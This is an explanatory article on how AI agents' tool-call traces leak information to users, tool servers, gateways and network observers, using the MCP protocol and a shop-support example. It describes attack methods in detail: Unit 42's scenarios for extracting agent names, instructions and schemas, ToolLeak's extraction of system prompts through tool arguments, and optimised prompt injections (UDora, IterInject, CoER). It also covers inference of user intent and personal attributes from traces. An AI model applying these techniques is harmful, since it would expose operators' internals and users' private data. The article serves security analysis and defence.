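# Information leakage across the tools of AI agents: exposed execution traces and chained tool attacks

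## What an execution trace contains and who can see it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that do things like read a file, query a database, issue a refund or send a message. Each tool call is a structured request from the model to run a named function with given arguments. The execution trace records the tools' names, the arguments, the results and the order of events. People and services that can see part of a trace can learn how the application works and what its users are doing. The output of one tool also often ends up in the input of the next, so private information sometimes reaches a tool that should never have received it.

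### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, usually an agent framework, does the acting, in a cycle that most agents share:

1. The framework assembles the context, meaning all the text the model has before it when it chooses the next step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls.
2. The model processes the context and produces either an answer or a tool call.
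3. The framework parses the call and, in some applications, asks the user to approve it.
4. The framework runs the function, or sends the call to the server that hosts it.
5. The result (or an error message) joins the context, and the cycle goes back to the model until it produces an answer.

When a coding agent needs a project's README file, the model returns a tool call, which is a few lines of JSON with a call id, the tool's name and arguments such as the file's path, as Holmwood shows in *Mind the Gap* (2026). The id links the later result to the call.

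Beretta, Carlock and Pease give an example from security monitoring in *MCP Tools*. A user asks for a summary of the alerts on one machine, and the model emits a call to `get_alerts` with the machine's name. The application sends the raw alerts back to the model, which summarizes them for the user. The company hosting the model therefore receives the raw alerts, even if the user sees only the summary. Whether anyone approves the call before it runs depends on the application's design, and Beretta and colleagues observe that users of agents now tend to accept calls wholesale.

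### Tool schemas and the Model Context Protocol

Before the model can call a tool, the framework has to describe it in a tool schema, which contains the tool's name, a text explaining what it does, and a definition of its arguments. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025), a security analysis of agents with many tools, lists a fourth element, the function that contains the tool's code. The model chooses calls and fills in their arguments without seeing that code.

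Take an invented example. A shop runs a customer-support agent with four tools, each on its own server:

- `read_ticket(ticket_id)` fetches a customer's message from the help desk.
- `lookup_customer(customer_id, include_payment)` fetches an account record from the customer database, with card details if the second argument is true.
- `issue_refund(order_id, amount, override_limit)` pays money back.
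- `send_email(to, body)` sends a message to any address.

The schema of the refund tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order. Amounts above $200 need override_limit = true.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"},
      "override_limit": {"type": "boolean"}
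    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The model needs the sentence about $200 to use the tool properly, but that sentence also states an internal rule of the shop. Beretta and colleagues explain that a typical application loads the descriptions of all its tools at the start of a session, so the rule is in the context even if no one asks for a refund.

Many agents get their schemas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools on separate servers. Its maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that the user runs or visits. It keeps the conversation and communicates with the model. Each client runs inside the host and connects to exactly one server, which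 offers the tools.

*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes two main messages. A client sends `tools/list` to request a server's schemas, and `tools/call` to call a tool by name with arguments. The result may contain text, images, audio, links or structured data. A failed call produces an error, and clients should pass ordinary execution errors on to the model so that it can correct itself. The specification's sample error, for a travel booking, contains today's date and the rule that the departure date must be in the future. Such errors are also part of the trace, and they can reveal the rule that the call broke.

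Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states the principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history. This limits what a server receives directly, but the model can still copy text from one server's result into a call to another, and the protocol leaves the host to control such transfers.

Organisations with many tools often put a gateway between clients and servers. All calls to the servers pass through it, so it can check permissions, limit traffic and route requests.

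### The trace, written out

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, give a definition that suits the whole subject. A trace of $n$ calls is the list

$$T = (c_1, \dots, c_n).$$

Each call $c_i$ has four parts: the server's address, $e_i$; the tool's name and visible documentation, including its schema, $t_i$; the arguments, $a_i$; and the response, $r_i$, which is either a result or an error. The trace also includes the order of the calls. It excludes the dialogue between user and agent and any reasoning the model does not put into a call.

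Suppose a customer, Dana Reyes, has filed a ticket to ask which card the shop charged for an order, and now asks about it in the chat window on the shop's website. The support agent might produce this trace (leaving out the schemas to save space):

| Call | Server | Tool | Arguments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $c_1$ | Help desk | `read_ticket` | `ticket_id: "T-4821"` | `customer_id: "C-207"`, `text: "Which card did you charge for order 7731? Please email me."` |
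| $c_2$ | Customer database | `lookup_customer` | `customer_id: "C-207"`, `include_payment: true` | `name: "Dana Reyes"`, `email: "dana@example.com"`, `address: "12 Elm Street"`, `card: "Visa ending 4417"` |
| $c_3$ | Mail | `send_email` | `to: "dana@example.com"`, `body: "Hello Dana, we charged order 7731 to your Visa ending 4417."` | `status: "sent"` |

Although the definition excludes the dialogue, a reader of this table can reconstruct most of it, because the ticket quotes the question and the email contains the answer. The table also shows a tool chain, a sequence in which the output of one tool affects the arguments or choice of a later one. The customer number in the result of `read_ticket` became an argument of `lookup_customer`, and the card digits from `lookup_customer` went into the email. Here `lookup_customer` is a source tool, which brings data into the context, and `send_email`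 is a sink tool, which can send data out of the application. `lookup_customer` also returned Dana's street address, which the task didn't require.

Traces in practice run longer. The 4,000 simulated tasks of Duan and colleagues produced 67,950 calls, or about 17 per task.

Since July 2026, traces can also contain values that used to stay hidden in the connection. The version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released that month removed protocol-level sessions. A server that has to remember a shopping basket or an open database transaction now returns an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. MCP's maintainers prefer this arrangement because the model can see the handle, but anyone who reads the trace can see it too. On a server without authentication, anyone who has the handle can use it to access the basket or transaction, so the specification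 recommends random handles with a limited lifetime.

### Who sees which part

An observer is any party that can see all or part of a trace. Duan and colleagues distinguish a local observer, such as a tool server that receives only its own calls, from a global observer, such as a gateway that receives the complete trace. A global observer can also combine the traces of several tasks if a persistent user identity links them. The table below describes these observers in more detail.

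| Observer | What it can see | In the support example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End user | Their own messages and the answer, plus any calls that the application shows or sends to the browser | Anything from none of the calls to all three |
| Single tool server | The calls that clients send to it, its own results, and the name and version of the client application | The mail server gets Dana's email address and card digits, but not the ticket or her street address |
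| Gateway | Every call that passes through it, for all the servers behind it, often across many sessions | All three calls, in order |
| Logging service | Whichever fields the developers record | Tool names and arguments, perhaps without results |
| Network observer | For encrypted traffic: the addresses contacted, and the timing and size of messages | Contact with a help desk, a database and a mail server within a few seconds |

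The company that hosts the model receives the whole context at every step, including the dialogue, which is more than any trace contains.

The July 2026 version of MCP makes parts of the trace easier for intermediaries to read. Over HTTP, a client must now copy the tool's name into a header, `Mcp-Name`, so that a gateway can route and meter calls without opening the message body. A tool's author can also mark individual arguments, which the client must then copy into headers. If the author marked `customer_id` in the shop's database server, each lookup would carry the value C-207 in a header, and any proxy that logs headers would store it.

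In the accepted proposal for these headers, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol warn that the copied values will be visible to load balancers, proxies and logging systems. They recommend that tool authors not mark passwords, keys, tokens or personal data for copying, but they don't require it. Clients must reject incorrectly formatted markings, but they don't have to reject a correctly formatted marking on a sensitive field. When the server uses HTTPS, the headers are encrypted in transit, so a stranger on the same Wi-Fi cannot read them, but a proxy that decrypts the traffic can.

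The data a logging service receives depends on the agent's telemetry settings. Holmwood ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with more telemetry options switched on than the vendor's instructions suggest, and examined its records in OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such logs. The record of one call contained the tool's name, the call id, the full command, the duration, whether the call succeeded, and details of the user and organisation. It included the output's size but not the output itself, which is available only through a separate tracing feature still in beta.

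In the notation above, such a log contains $a_i$ but not $r_i$. It can still expose data from a result if the agent passes that data to another tool. In the support example, the card digits first appear in the response of `lookup_customer`, but the log still records them one step later as an argument of `send_email`.

When an agent runs on a user's own machine, security software can also monitor the operating system for the processes that a tool call starts, with their command lines. These records are noisy. Holmwood recorded around 900 process events in a session with a single tool call, and none of them included a call id.

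A network observer who cannot decrypt the traffic sees the least, but Duan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that inferred users' traits from the traffic metadata such an observer can see.

### How calls reach the end user

The table's row for end users is the vaguest because what they can see depends on choices that developers make or inherit from their framework. For example, the defaults in LangChain, a widely used open-source framework, have changed.

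In LangChain's legacy `AgentExecutor` class, the option to return intermediate steps is off by default, according to *return_intermediate_steps*. A developer who turns it on gets the steps as an extra key in the return value, according to LangChain's *Access intermediate steps*. A separate verbose mode prints some intermediate logs to the console, and LangChain's older documentation says this mode's default follows a global setting. Normally the developer sees the console and the user does not, but in command-line programs they may be the same person.

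The current interface exposes tool calls more readily. LangChain's *Event streaming* describes a run object with a channel for each kind of event. One channel, `stream.toolCalls`, carries every call's name, input, output and errors. The component behind it is built into agents made with `createAgent`, so developers who stream events this way have the calls available by default. Another channel, `message.toolCalls`, delivers the arguments piece by piece while the model is still producing them, so a check that runs only when the tool executes would come too late to keep a secret argument out of that stream. When one agent calls another, the stream can also include the second agent's name and the tool call that started it, which reveals part of the application's structure.

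All of this first reaches the developer's own code, which can forward everything, a selection or just the answer. A developer can easily forward too much. LangChain's documentation shows that in "updates" mode, which the developer selects by name, an agent that makes one tool call emits its request, then the tool's result, then the final reply. A server that passes this stream straight to the browser exposes the trace to the user. LangGraph, the library underneath LangChain's agents, also has an optional "tools" mode, which LangChain recommends for showing progress and partial results on screen.

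LangChain's ready-made component for web pages, `useStream`, gathers the name, arguments, id and result of each tool call into one list, and its guide shows developers how to display a card for every call. LangChain's reference entry *toolCalls* describes a similar list, also meant for display, that pairs each request with its result. Even if a developer leaves out the cards, a user can read the calls with the browser's developer tools once the list has reached the browser.

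Other projects have standardised the same traffic. The Agent User Interaction protocol (AG-UI), introduced by the CopilotKit team, is an open standard for communication between agents and the pages or apps that people use, according to Pydantic's *Agent User Interaction (AG-UI) Protocol*. AG-UI's *Events* puts tool calls in their own category, and CopilotKit's *Events* lists separate event types for a call's start, arguments, end and result. An application does not necessarily send every event type that the protocol defines. In at least one framework, though, every streaming response consists of AG-UI events, according to TanStack's *AG-UI Event Definitions*. Vercel's AI SDK, another toolkit for web applications, has its own stream events for tool inputs, beginning with `tool-input-start`.

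LangChain's older default was to return only the answer, while its current streaming interface includes the tool calls and leaves the filtering to the developer. The documentation does not show how many deployed applications skip this filtering.

### Reading the trace and moving the data

Everything above involves two problems that can occur independently. One is that somebody reads the trace, which can happen even when the task goes perfectly and Dana gets the right email. An employee of the gateway's operator can look up her card digits, and Dana can open her browser's developer tools and discover that the shop's agent has an argument named `include_payment`.

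The other problem is that data moves to the wrong tool. If the agent emails Dana's account record to a stranger, the harm happens even if nobody opens a log. The model may do this by accident, through data over-exposure, which means sending a tool more than the user intended or the tool needed. An attacker may also cause it with a malicious tool, whose description or code is written to misuse the agent that installs it. Attackers who don't control a tool usually use indirect prompt injection. They plant instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A support ticket can carry such instructions because the text that `read_ticket` returns enters the same context as the shop's own directions to the model.

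A measure against either exposed traces or chained tool attacks may do nothing for the other problem, or make it worse. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, so that the user can stop data from leaving by accident or through an attack. This has little downside for a programmer running a coding agent on a laptop, who owns the files and chose the tools. The same display in the shop's chat window would reveal tool names and arguments to any customer who asks a question. Redaction, which removes sensitive values before a record is stored or shown, can keep the card digits out of a log, but it cannot recall an email already sent to the wrong address.

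## What users can learn about an application from its visible tool calls

Suppose the shop's website sends its support agent's tool calls to the browser, and Dana Reyes looks at them in the developer tools to find out why the answer took so long. The three calls about her card contain a lot of information that the shop never meant to publish.

### Reading the shop's trace

From the names `read_ticket`, `lookup_customer` and `send_email`, Dana learns that the agent can open help-desk tickets, read account records and send mail. She might have guessed that, but the arguments are harder to guess. `include_payment: true` suggests that the model chooses whether account records include card details. The `to` field of `send_email` holds an ordinary address, so the model probably chooses the recipient too. Customers can try to influence both choices through the chat.

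The order of the calls shows the workflow, especially where a value recurs. The customer number C-207 appears first in the ticket and then in the lookup, which suggests that the agent identifies customers by their tickets rather than their login. If ticket numbers run in sequence, T-4820 probably belongs to someone else. Dana may be able to read that ticket through the agent if the help-desk server doesn't check who is making the request.

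Errors can give away more than successful calls. Say Dana later asks for a refund of $250. The record of the failed call might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "7731", "amount": 250, "override_limit": false},
  "error": "refunds-db-2: limit is 200; override_limit needs role manager"
}
```

The record contains the refund limit, the option that lifts it, the role that may use the option, and what looks like the name of a database. Dana can now ask for the refund in the chat with `override_limit` switched on. The request fails if the refund server checks the logged-in user's role, but if the server accepts whatever the model sends, knowing the option's name may be enough to get the refund.

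An application that displays only the names of its tools, as a progress indicator might, keeps the options and identifiers private but still reveals its capabilities and workflow.

### What the agent says about its tools

Turning off the display of tool calls doesn't fully hide the tools, because the model has their schemas in its context and can describe them in its answers. *Your Planner Knows About Tools Your User Can't Call*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, gives the example of a customer on a free plan who asks for a refund. The agent declines and says that only managers can issue one. The refusal is correct, but the customer now knows that the application has a refund tool and a manager role.

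Clarifying questions can be just as informative. If the agent asks whether to do a hard or soft delete, the user learns the permitted values of an argument. Some applications also stream the model's plan to the user. The plan sometimes contains account numbers or the names of internal feature flags, which the model has copied from the developer's instructions or from tool descriptions.

This happens because most frameworks give the model the complete list of tools and check the user's permissions only when a tool runs. The post recommends that the application filter the list for each user before passing it to the model, and that the server check permissions again when a tool is called. With a filtered list, the model can truthfully answer that it has no refund tool. Developers who cache prompts to save money then need a separate cache for each set of permissions, since a shared one could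 put a manager's tool list into a customer's session.

Filtering the list only removes whole tools, though. A customer who may request small refunds through the agent needs `issue_refund`, so the sentence about the $200 limit and the name of the override stay in the context. To remove them, the shop would have to enforce the limit in the server's code and give managers a separate tool.

The post also describes a test for developers. They log in as the least privileged kind of user, ask directly and indirectly about tools that user may not call, and search the answers for the tools' names and arguments. According to tianpan.co, most agents leak on 15–40% of such questions the first time, but the post gives no data, so the figure is at best one practitioner's impression.

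### Using the agent's internals against it

A report by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, last updated in May 2025, describes what more deliberate users can do. The researchers asked an application directly for details of its internals, then used such details in further attacks.

They built the same investment assistant twice, once in CrewAI and once in AutoGen, two open-source frameworks for applications with several agents. Both versions had the same instructions, language models and tools. An orchestration agent talks to the customer and delegates work to two others. The news agent can search the web and read pages. The stock agent can query and update the portfolio database, fetch share prices and run Python code. The researchers ran nine attack scenarios on both versions, each at the start of a new session:

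| Scenario | What the attacker obtains | What the attacker uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the agents | Names and roles of all agents | A question to the orchestration agent |
| Extract instructions | Each agent's instructions | The agents' names |
| Extract tool schemas | Inputs and outputs of each tool | The agents' names |
| Reach the internal network | Content from a private web server | The web reader's unrestricted network access |
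| Read mounted files | Credentials stored on the host machine | The path of the shared directory |
| Steal a cloud token | Access to other cloud services | The code tool and a standard cloud address |
| Inject database commands | Transactions of all users | The transaction tool and a flaw in its code |
| Request another user's record | One transaction of another user | That transaction's number |
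| Plant instructions in a web page | A victim's conversation history | The web reader's name and schema |

The first three scenarios build on one another to recover the list of agents, their instructions and their tool schemas. The orchestration agent needs information about its coworkers to delegate to them, so it can also list them for a customer. AutoGen puts this information in built-in hand-over tools, with descriptions of what each coworker does. Customers can talk only to the orchestration agent, but it typically forwards a request to whichever agent the request names. An attacker who has the names can therefore question the news agent and the stock agent about their instructions and tools.

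Several later scenarios use what these three recover. To steal files through the stock agent's code tool, the attacker needs to know which directory the tool shares with the host machine. Developers often write that path into the tool's description or the agent's instructions because the agent needs it for normal work. The web page scenario relies even more on such knowledge. Unit 42 assumes that the attacker knows the web reader's name and schema, and the planted text specifies which tool to call and where in the requested URL to put the conversation history. The victim is another user of the assistant. An attacker could collect the schema as an ordinary customer and then plant the text on a news site that other customers ask about.

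Other scenarios need little preparation. The researchers reached the private server by asking the assistant to read a "news" website at an internal address. They saw another customer's transaction by supplying its number, because the code behind the tool never checked who owned the record. Hiding the tool's name would have done little to stop a request that any customer could make in plain words.

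Unit 42 concludes that most of these weaknesses come from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, and that neither framework is itself vulnerable. The report gives no success rates, and the researchers did not repeat the later attacks without the recovered details. It therefore explains how reconnaissance can help an attacker, but not how much harder the attack would be without it. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, sells a product that filters such attacks.

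### ToolLeak

The methods so far rely on what the agent writes in the chat, where developers can train models to refuse requests for their internal instructions. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, found that models often refuse less when they are filling in the arguments of a tool call. Their technique, ToolLeak, works as follows:

1. The attacker installs a coding agent on their own computer and connects it to an MCP server that they have written.
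2. The server offers a tool with a text argument, and the schema describes this argument as the place for the agent's internal instructions.
3. The attacker gives the agent a task that leads it to call the tool.
4. The model fills in the argument as it would fill in the city for a weather tool, by copying from its context.
5. The agent's interface shows a preview of the call with its arguments, and the attacker reads the instructions there.

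The attacker can also read them in the requests that arrive at the server. Nobody else has to be involved, because a commercial coding agent comes with the same instructions for every customer, and whatever the attacker recovers at home applies to other people's installations as well. (A malicious tool on a victim's machine can extract the victim's own context in a similar way, which a later section covers.)

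ToolLeak works only if the instructions are in the context, the argument accepts free text, and the agent forwards the argument without removing anything sensitive. An argument that accepts only a date could leak very little information.

Xie and colleagues tested six coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. Most of these are proprietary, so the researchers had no official copy of the instructions to compare their results with. They first built imitations, using instructions that a security researcher had extracted from the real products and published. They ran each imitation on five models: Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The baselines were PLeak, which uses an optimiser to search for an effective question, and eight attacks through the chat, such as asking the model to repeat its instructions, or to ignore them and then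 repeat them.

One measure was semantic similarity, where 1 means the recovered text matches the original in meaning. ToolLeak averaged between 0.891 for Claude Code and 0.958 for Cline, and no baseline reached 0.70 on any agent. The other measure was edit distance, which compares the wording and is 0 for an exact copy. ToolLeak scored between 0.375 for Cursor and 0.647 for Claude Code. Its distance was the lowest on every agent, but the best baseline on Claude Code was close, at 0.655. These scores suggest that the attack usually recovered the content of the instructions without reproducing them word for word.

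The researchers then attacked the real products, in 25 combinations of agent and model. They had no original to compare against, so they pooled all the sentences that any method had recovered from a combination and scored each method by the share of the pool it recovered. They ran every method ten times and kept the run that recovered the most. ToolLeak had the highest score in 18 of the 25 combinations, often at or near 1.00.

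ToolLeak can score 1.00 even if it recovers only part of the instructions, because when the baselines recover nothing, the pool it is scored against contains only its own sentences. Xie and colleagues did inspect the recovered text by hand and found coherent instructions, such as role descriptions, tool schemas and safety rules. The scores therefore support the claim that ToolLeak recovers real instructions more reliably than the older attacks do, but they don't measure what share of the instructions it recovers.

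No method recovered anything in five of the other seven combinations: Cursor, Copilot, Windsurf and Trae with GPT-5, and Trae with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the last two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the older chat attacks did better than ToolLeak. The best of them scored 0.87 on Copilot and 0.78 on Cursor, while ToolLeak scored 0.13 and 0. The researchers suspect that Gemini filters tool arguments more strictly than chat answers. But ToolLeak scored 1.00 on Cline with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, so the software around the model must matter too.

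All the models in the recovery tests date from 2025. Xie and colleagues later tested newer models, but only for a follow-on attack in which a malicious tool gets the agent to run the attacker's commands.

The researchers used the recovered instructions to prepare that attack. The instructions contained the name of each agent's command-running tool and the format that the agent's developers used. They also showed which agents had relevant safety rules, which could help an attacker choose a target. Trae and Cline restricted commands from external sources, while Cursor had no comparable clause. However, all six agents received the same attack with small adjustments, and the researchers never ran it without the recovered details, so it is unknown how much ToolLeak contributed to its success.

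Removing the preview would not stop ToolLeak, because the attacker runs the server that receives the arguments. Xie and colleagues also ran two automatic detectors on the tool's description, one for unnatural text and one trained to recognise prompt injection, and both classified it as harmless. Checking the arguments for internal instructions before they leave the agent would address the leak directly.

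### Whether seeing the trace helps an attacker

Several studies report large gains for attacks that use feedback from watching the agent respond. Most of them also change other things about the attack, so the feedback may not account for all of the gain.

*UDora* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025) presents an attack built around the agent's own reasoning. The attacker records the agent's response, finds places in the reasoning where the name of the target tool would fit, and adjusts a planted string until the model is likely to write that name there. The attacker then records the agent's response to the new string and repeats the process. The researchers tested the attack on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, choosing cases where inserting the malicious instruction alone had failed. When the agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, it chose the attacker's tool in 99% of cases.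 The best baseline, an optimiser that aims for a fixed opening sentence, succeeded in 77%.

The 99% success rate includes every case where at least one of several UDora configurations worked. The better of its two optimisation modes reached 93% alone. The attack also needs the probabilities that the model assigned to each word, which an ordinary display of tool calls does not include. The main comparison is between two ways of optimising a string, both with access to the model, rather than between an attacker who sees the trace and one who doesn't.

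*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker watch the agent's visible tool calls and results, which is closer to what a real observer might have. The attacker classifies each failure (for example, the agent ignored the planted text, or noticed and refused it), and a language model rewrites the text accordingly. On InjecAgent's tests of harmful actions, with Qwen3.5-27B as the victim, the attack success rate rose from 24.17% for a good opening attempt to 66.67% with rewriting. But the rewriting attacker also had more attempts, which may explain some of the gain, and the comparison can't separate their effect from that of rewriting.

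The best-controlled test is in an appendix to *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about defences. The researchers trained a model to attack tool-using agents by planting text in tool results, up to three times per task. Between attempts, the attacking model could see the agent's public trace but not its private instructions or reasoning. The researchers then removed parts of this feedback while keeping the limit of three attempts. The victim was Qwen3.5-9B without extra defensive training.

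| What the attacking model could see | Successes in 1,187 cases | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trace and its own earlier attempts | 460 | 38.75% |
| Everything except the agent's updated behaviour | 437 | 36.82% |
| A feedback history from other tasks | 427 | 35.97% |
| Everything except its own earlier attempts | 425 | 35.80% |
| Neither traces nor history | 351 | 29.57% |

The attacker succeeded about 9 percentage points more often with all the feedback than with none, a gap unlikely to be due to chance in 1,187 cases. The most relevant condition for visible tool calls is the one that left the agent's updated behaviour out of the feedback, which lowered the success rate by only 1.94 points. Random variation alone could easily produce a difference that small, and the researchers ran each condition with a single random seed.

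Oddly, the attacker did much better with feedback from other tasks than with no history at all, even though that feedback contained nothing about how the agent was responding in the current task. The attacker may have learned something general from the other tasks. Alternatively, a model trained to attack with a history may perform badly without one, in which case the 9-point gap overstates the value of the information.

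Knowledge about the target from other sources also seems to help attackers a little. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) report in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* that planted instructions succeeded 4.1% more often when they correctly named the user and the model. Wrong names made the instructions slightly less effective.

None of these studies ran the same attack on the same application with its tool calls visible and then hidden. The CoER test suggests that, against one small model, live feedback gives an attacker at most a modest advantage. It does not cover slower reconnaissance, in which someone studies the schemas for a week and then writes an attack against other users.

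### Showing or hiding the calls

The main reason to show tool calls is that users can catch mistakes and attacks that the agent's final answer may not reveal. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, found that some successful injections leave no sign in the final answer, which is the only thing the user sees in their setup. A user who can see the calls might notice an email to a strange address. If the application shows the inputs before making the call, as MCP's guidance recommends, the user can stop the email.

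Visible tool calls only help users who read them. Beretta and colleagues observed that users now tend to approve calls wholesale, and few customers of an online shop would understand raw JSON. That is a good reason to show fewer calls in plainer language, starting with those that send data out or change something. The case for hiding every call is weaker, because a user who reads the record an hour later can still change a password or warn the shop.

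One argument for hiding the details is that attackers can use them. The planted web page in Unit 42's tests, described above, used a tool's name and schema, and a customer who has seen `override_limit` knows what to ask for. A business may also not want competitors to study its workflow. Most customers lose nothing when these details are hidden, because they can't act on a database name or an internal option.

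Hiding the calls often fails to keep the details secret. Unit 42's researchers recovered agents, instructions and schemas through the chat, and Xie and colleagues could read the agents' instructions at their own server without the interface showing them. When many people use a product, one successful attempt is enough, because the attacker can publish the result or use it against everyone else. Unit 42 recommends instructions that forbid the agent to disclose its tools, but warns that these are insufficient on their own. A server that checks permissions at every call protects the shop even after the details leak.

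Secrecy can still slow an attacker down, and it does no harm as long as developers don't rely on it in place of those checks and it doesn't hide what users need to protect themselves. A programmer whose coding agent is about to run a command should see the whole command. Dana needs to know that the shop's agent read her payment details and which address it sent them to, and the shop can tell her that without showing the names of its tools or the `include_payment` option. It has to remove those on the server, because she can read any data that reaches her browser, which is how she found them.

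## What tool providers and network observers can infer about users

To deliver the shop's email to Dana Reyes, the company that runs the mail server needs her address and the text of the message. If the company also keeps a copy and studies it, neither Dana nor the shop will notice, because the email arrives as usual.

Security researchers call a tool provider honest but curious, or semi-honest, if it serves every call correctly and asks for nothing beyond what the agent sends, but keeps and analyses what it receives. Testing the tool can't expose this, since a provider that deletes everything would return the same results. A network operator can also study the traffic that crosses its equipment, although encryption usually hides the contents.

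Such an observer may want to infer the user's current request or lasting facts about the user, such as their job, religion or health. The request is much easier to infer.

### Reconstructing the request

*IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a tool server can infer what the user asked the agent to do. It assumes that the user and the agent are trustworthy and that the tools run on remote servers owned by other companies. The server has access to its own tools' documentation, the arguments it receives and the results it returns, but not to the conversation.

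The attack, also named IntentMiner, gives these records to a language model, which works through each call as follows:

1. It guesses the purpose of the call from the tool's name and description.
2. It compares the arguments with the schema and makes the guess more specific.
3. It checks the guess against the result and corrects it if necessary.

The model then combines its conclusions about the separate calls into one statement of what the user wants. If $t_i$, $a_i$ and $r_i$ are the documentation, arguments and response of call $i$, as in the definition of a trace, the attack computes

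$$I_i = F(t_i, a_i, r_i), \qquad I = F_{\text{agg}}(I_1, \dots, I_n),$$

where $I_i$ is the intent inferred from one call and $I$ is the inferred request. Both functions are prompts to a language model.

One user in the test data asked which languages people commonly speak in Brazil. The agent called a tool named Get Languages for Country with the argument `BR`. The tool's name reveals the topic, the argument gives a country code, and the result, Portuguese, confirms that the code means Brazil.

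Some calls reveal personal details with hardly any inference. In another of the researchers' examples, a user with high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes asks for suitable foods and a diet plan. The agent passes all three conditions to a food recommender as arguments, so the server receives the diagnosis directly. The call to the diet planner also contains an age, a weight and a height, none of which appear in the quoted request.

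The researchers tested the attack on ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 machine-generated dialogues, 1,043 of which contain tool calls. They used three metrics:

- Intent alignment is the share of yes votes when three other language models judge whether the inferred request matches the real one.
- Text similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts, with 1 for the same meaning.
- The entity match ratio is the share of names in the real request, such as places and companies, that also appear in the inferred one.

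| Model that runs the attack | Intent alignment | Text similarity | Entity match ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.844 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.836 | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.832 | 0.806 | 0.810 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.781 |
| Qwen3 | 0.732 | 0.763 | 0.813 |

The paper's headline figure of over 85% applies only to the best of six models. The three judges' scores for any one model differed by at most 0.04, so the result doesn't depend much on which judge is used.

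Yao and colleagues' baselines used the same models and records with generic prompts, some of which told the model to reason step by step. IntentMiner improved intent alignment over these baselines by 16.73% on average. The other two metrics hardly changed, because all the methods begin their sentences in much the same way, which brings their text similarity scores closer, and any capable model can copy a name out of an argument. A provider would still learn a great deal from its logs without a specialised method.

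The attack uses the tool's purpose, the arguments and the results of a call. Removing any one of them lowered intent alignment by 14–22%. Removing the arguments also lowered the entity match ratio by 18–20%, and the question about Brazil became one about the languages of an unnamed country.

Two features of the test limit how well its results apply to real providers. The attacker sees all the calls the agent made for a request, as a company hosting every tool would. If the calls go to several companies, each sees only the calls it receives. The dialogues also rarely involve private matters. Only 204 of the 11,300 include the word "health", and some of those are about the environment.

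### Inferring who the user is

In October 2026, Duan and colleagues published PrivacyTrace, a benchmark that measures how well an observer can infer lasting facts about a user. They built it without real users:

1. They generated 1,000 adult profiles from 26 countries, and matched the mix of ages, incomes, religions and other traits to population statistics.
2. For each profile, a language model wrote one task in each of four domains: travel, health, shopping and career learning.
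3. A model played the user, and an agent carried out the task with real tools from 25 MCP servers. This produced the 4,000 runs and 67,950 tool calls mentioned earlier.
4. An attacking model received the tool calls without the conversation and had to guess 17 attributes.

Thirteen of the attributes describe the person: age, sex, ethnicity, citizenship, current location, birthplace, education, income, relationship status, religion, occupation, and one physical and one mental health condition (or none). The other four are identifiers: name, email address, phone number and government ID. The attack success rate is the share of guesses that match the profile. The attacker must guess every attribute, and failed or unreadable answers count as wrong.

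Some guesses will be right by luck, especially for an attribute like sex, so the researchers also asked the attacking model to fill in the profile without seeing any trace, using only its general knowledge of how common each value is.

| What the attacking model sees | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Only the list of attributes | 17.97% |
| Tool metadata and the order of calls | 14.53% |
| Metadata, order and results | 24.54% |
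| Metadata, order and arguments | 27.71% |
| The complete trace of one task | 26.25% |
| The linked traces of all four tasks | 32.77% |

The complete trace of one task lets the attacker guess about 4.5 of the 17 attributes correctly, compared with about 3 without any trace. Linking four tasks raises this to about 5.6.

Adding arguments to the metadata and call order raised the success rate by 13.18 points, and adding results instead raised it by 10.01 points. Both gains start from a low baseline, since metadata and order alone did worse than guessing with no trace. With arguments added, the success rate was 9.74 points higher than that of guessing. The low score for metadata and order suggests that the tools' names misled the attacking model, although the study doesn't establish the reason.

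The complete trace also did slightly worse than the version without results. A hotel search returns dozens of hotels the user will never visit, and such results may mislead an attacker who already has the user's city and budget from the arguments. A tool provider's advantage over an outsider therefore comes mainly from the arguments, which the provider needs to do its job.

An observer can benefit from seeing only part of the trace. In a comparison that weighted the different views equally, the success rate rose from 17.95% without a trace to 24.24% with a single server's calls and 27.33% with all the calls in the task. A single server thus gained about two thirds of the advantage that a gateway seeing every call would have. The most revealing servers included those for geocoding (turning addresses into coordinates), flight search, web search, weather and time.

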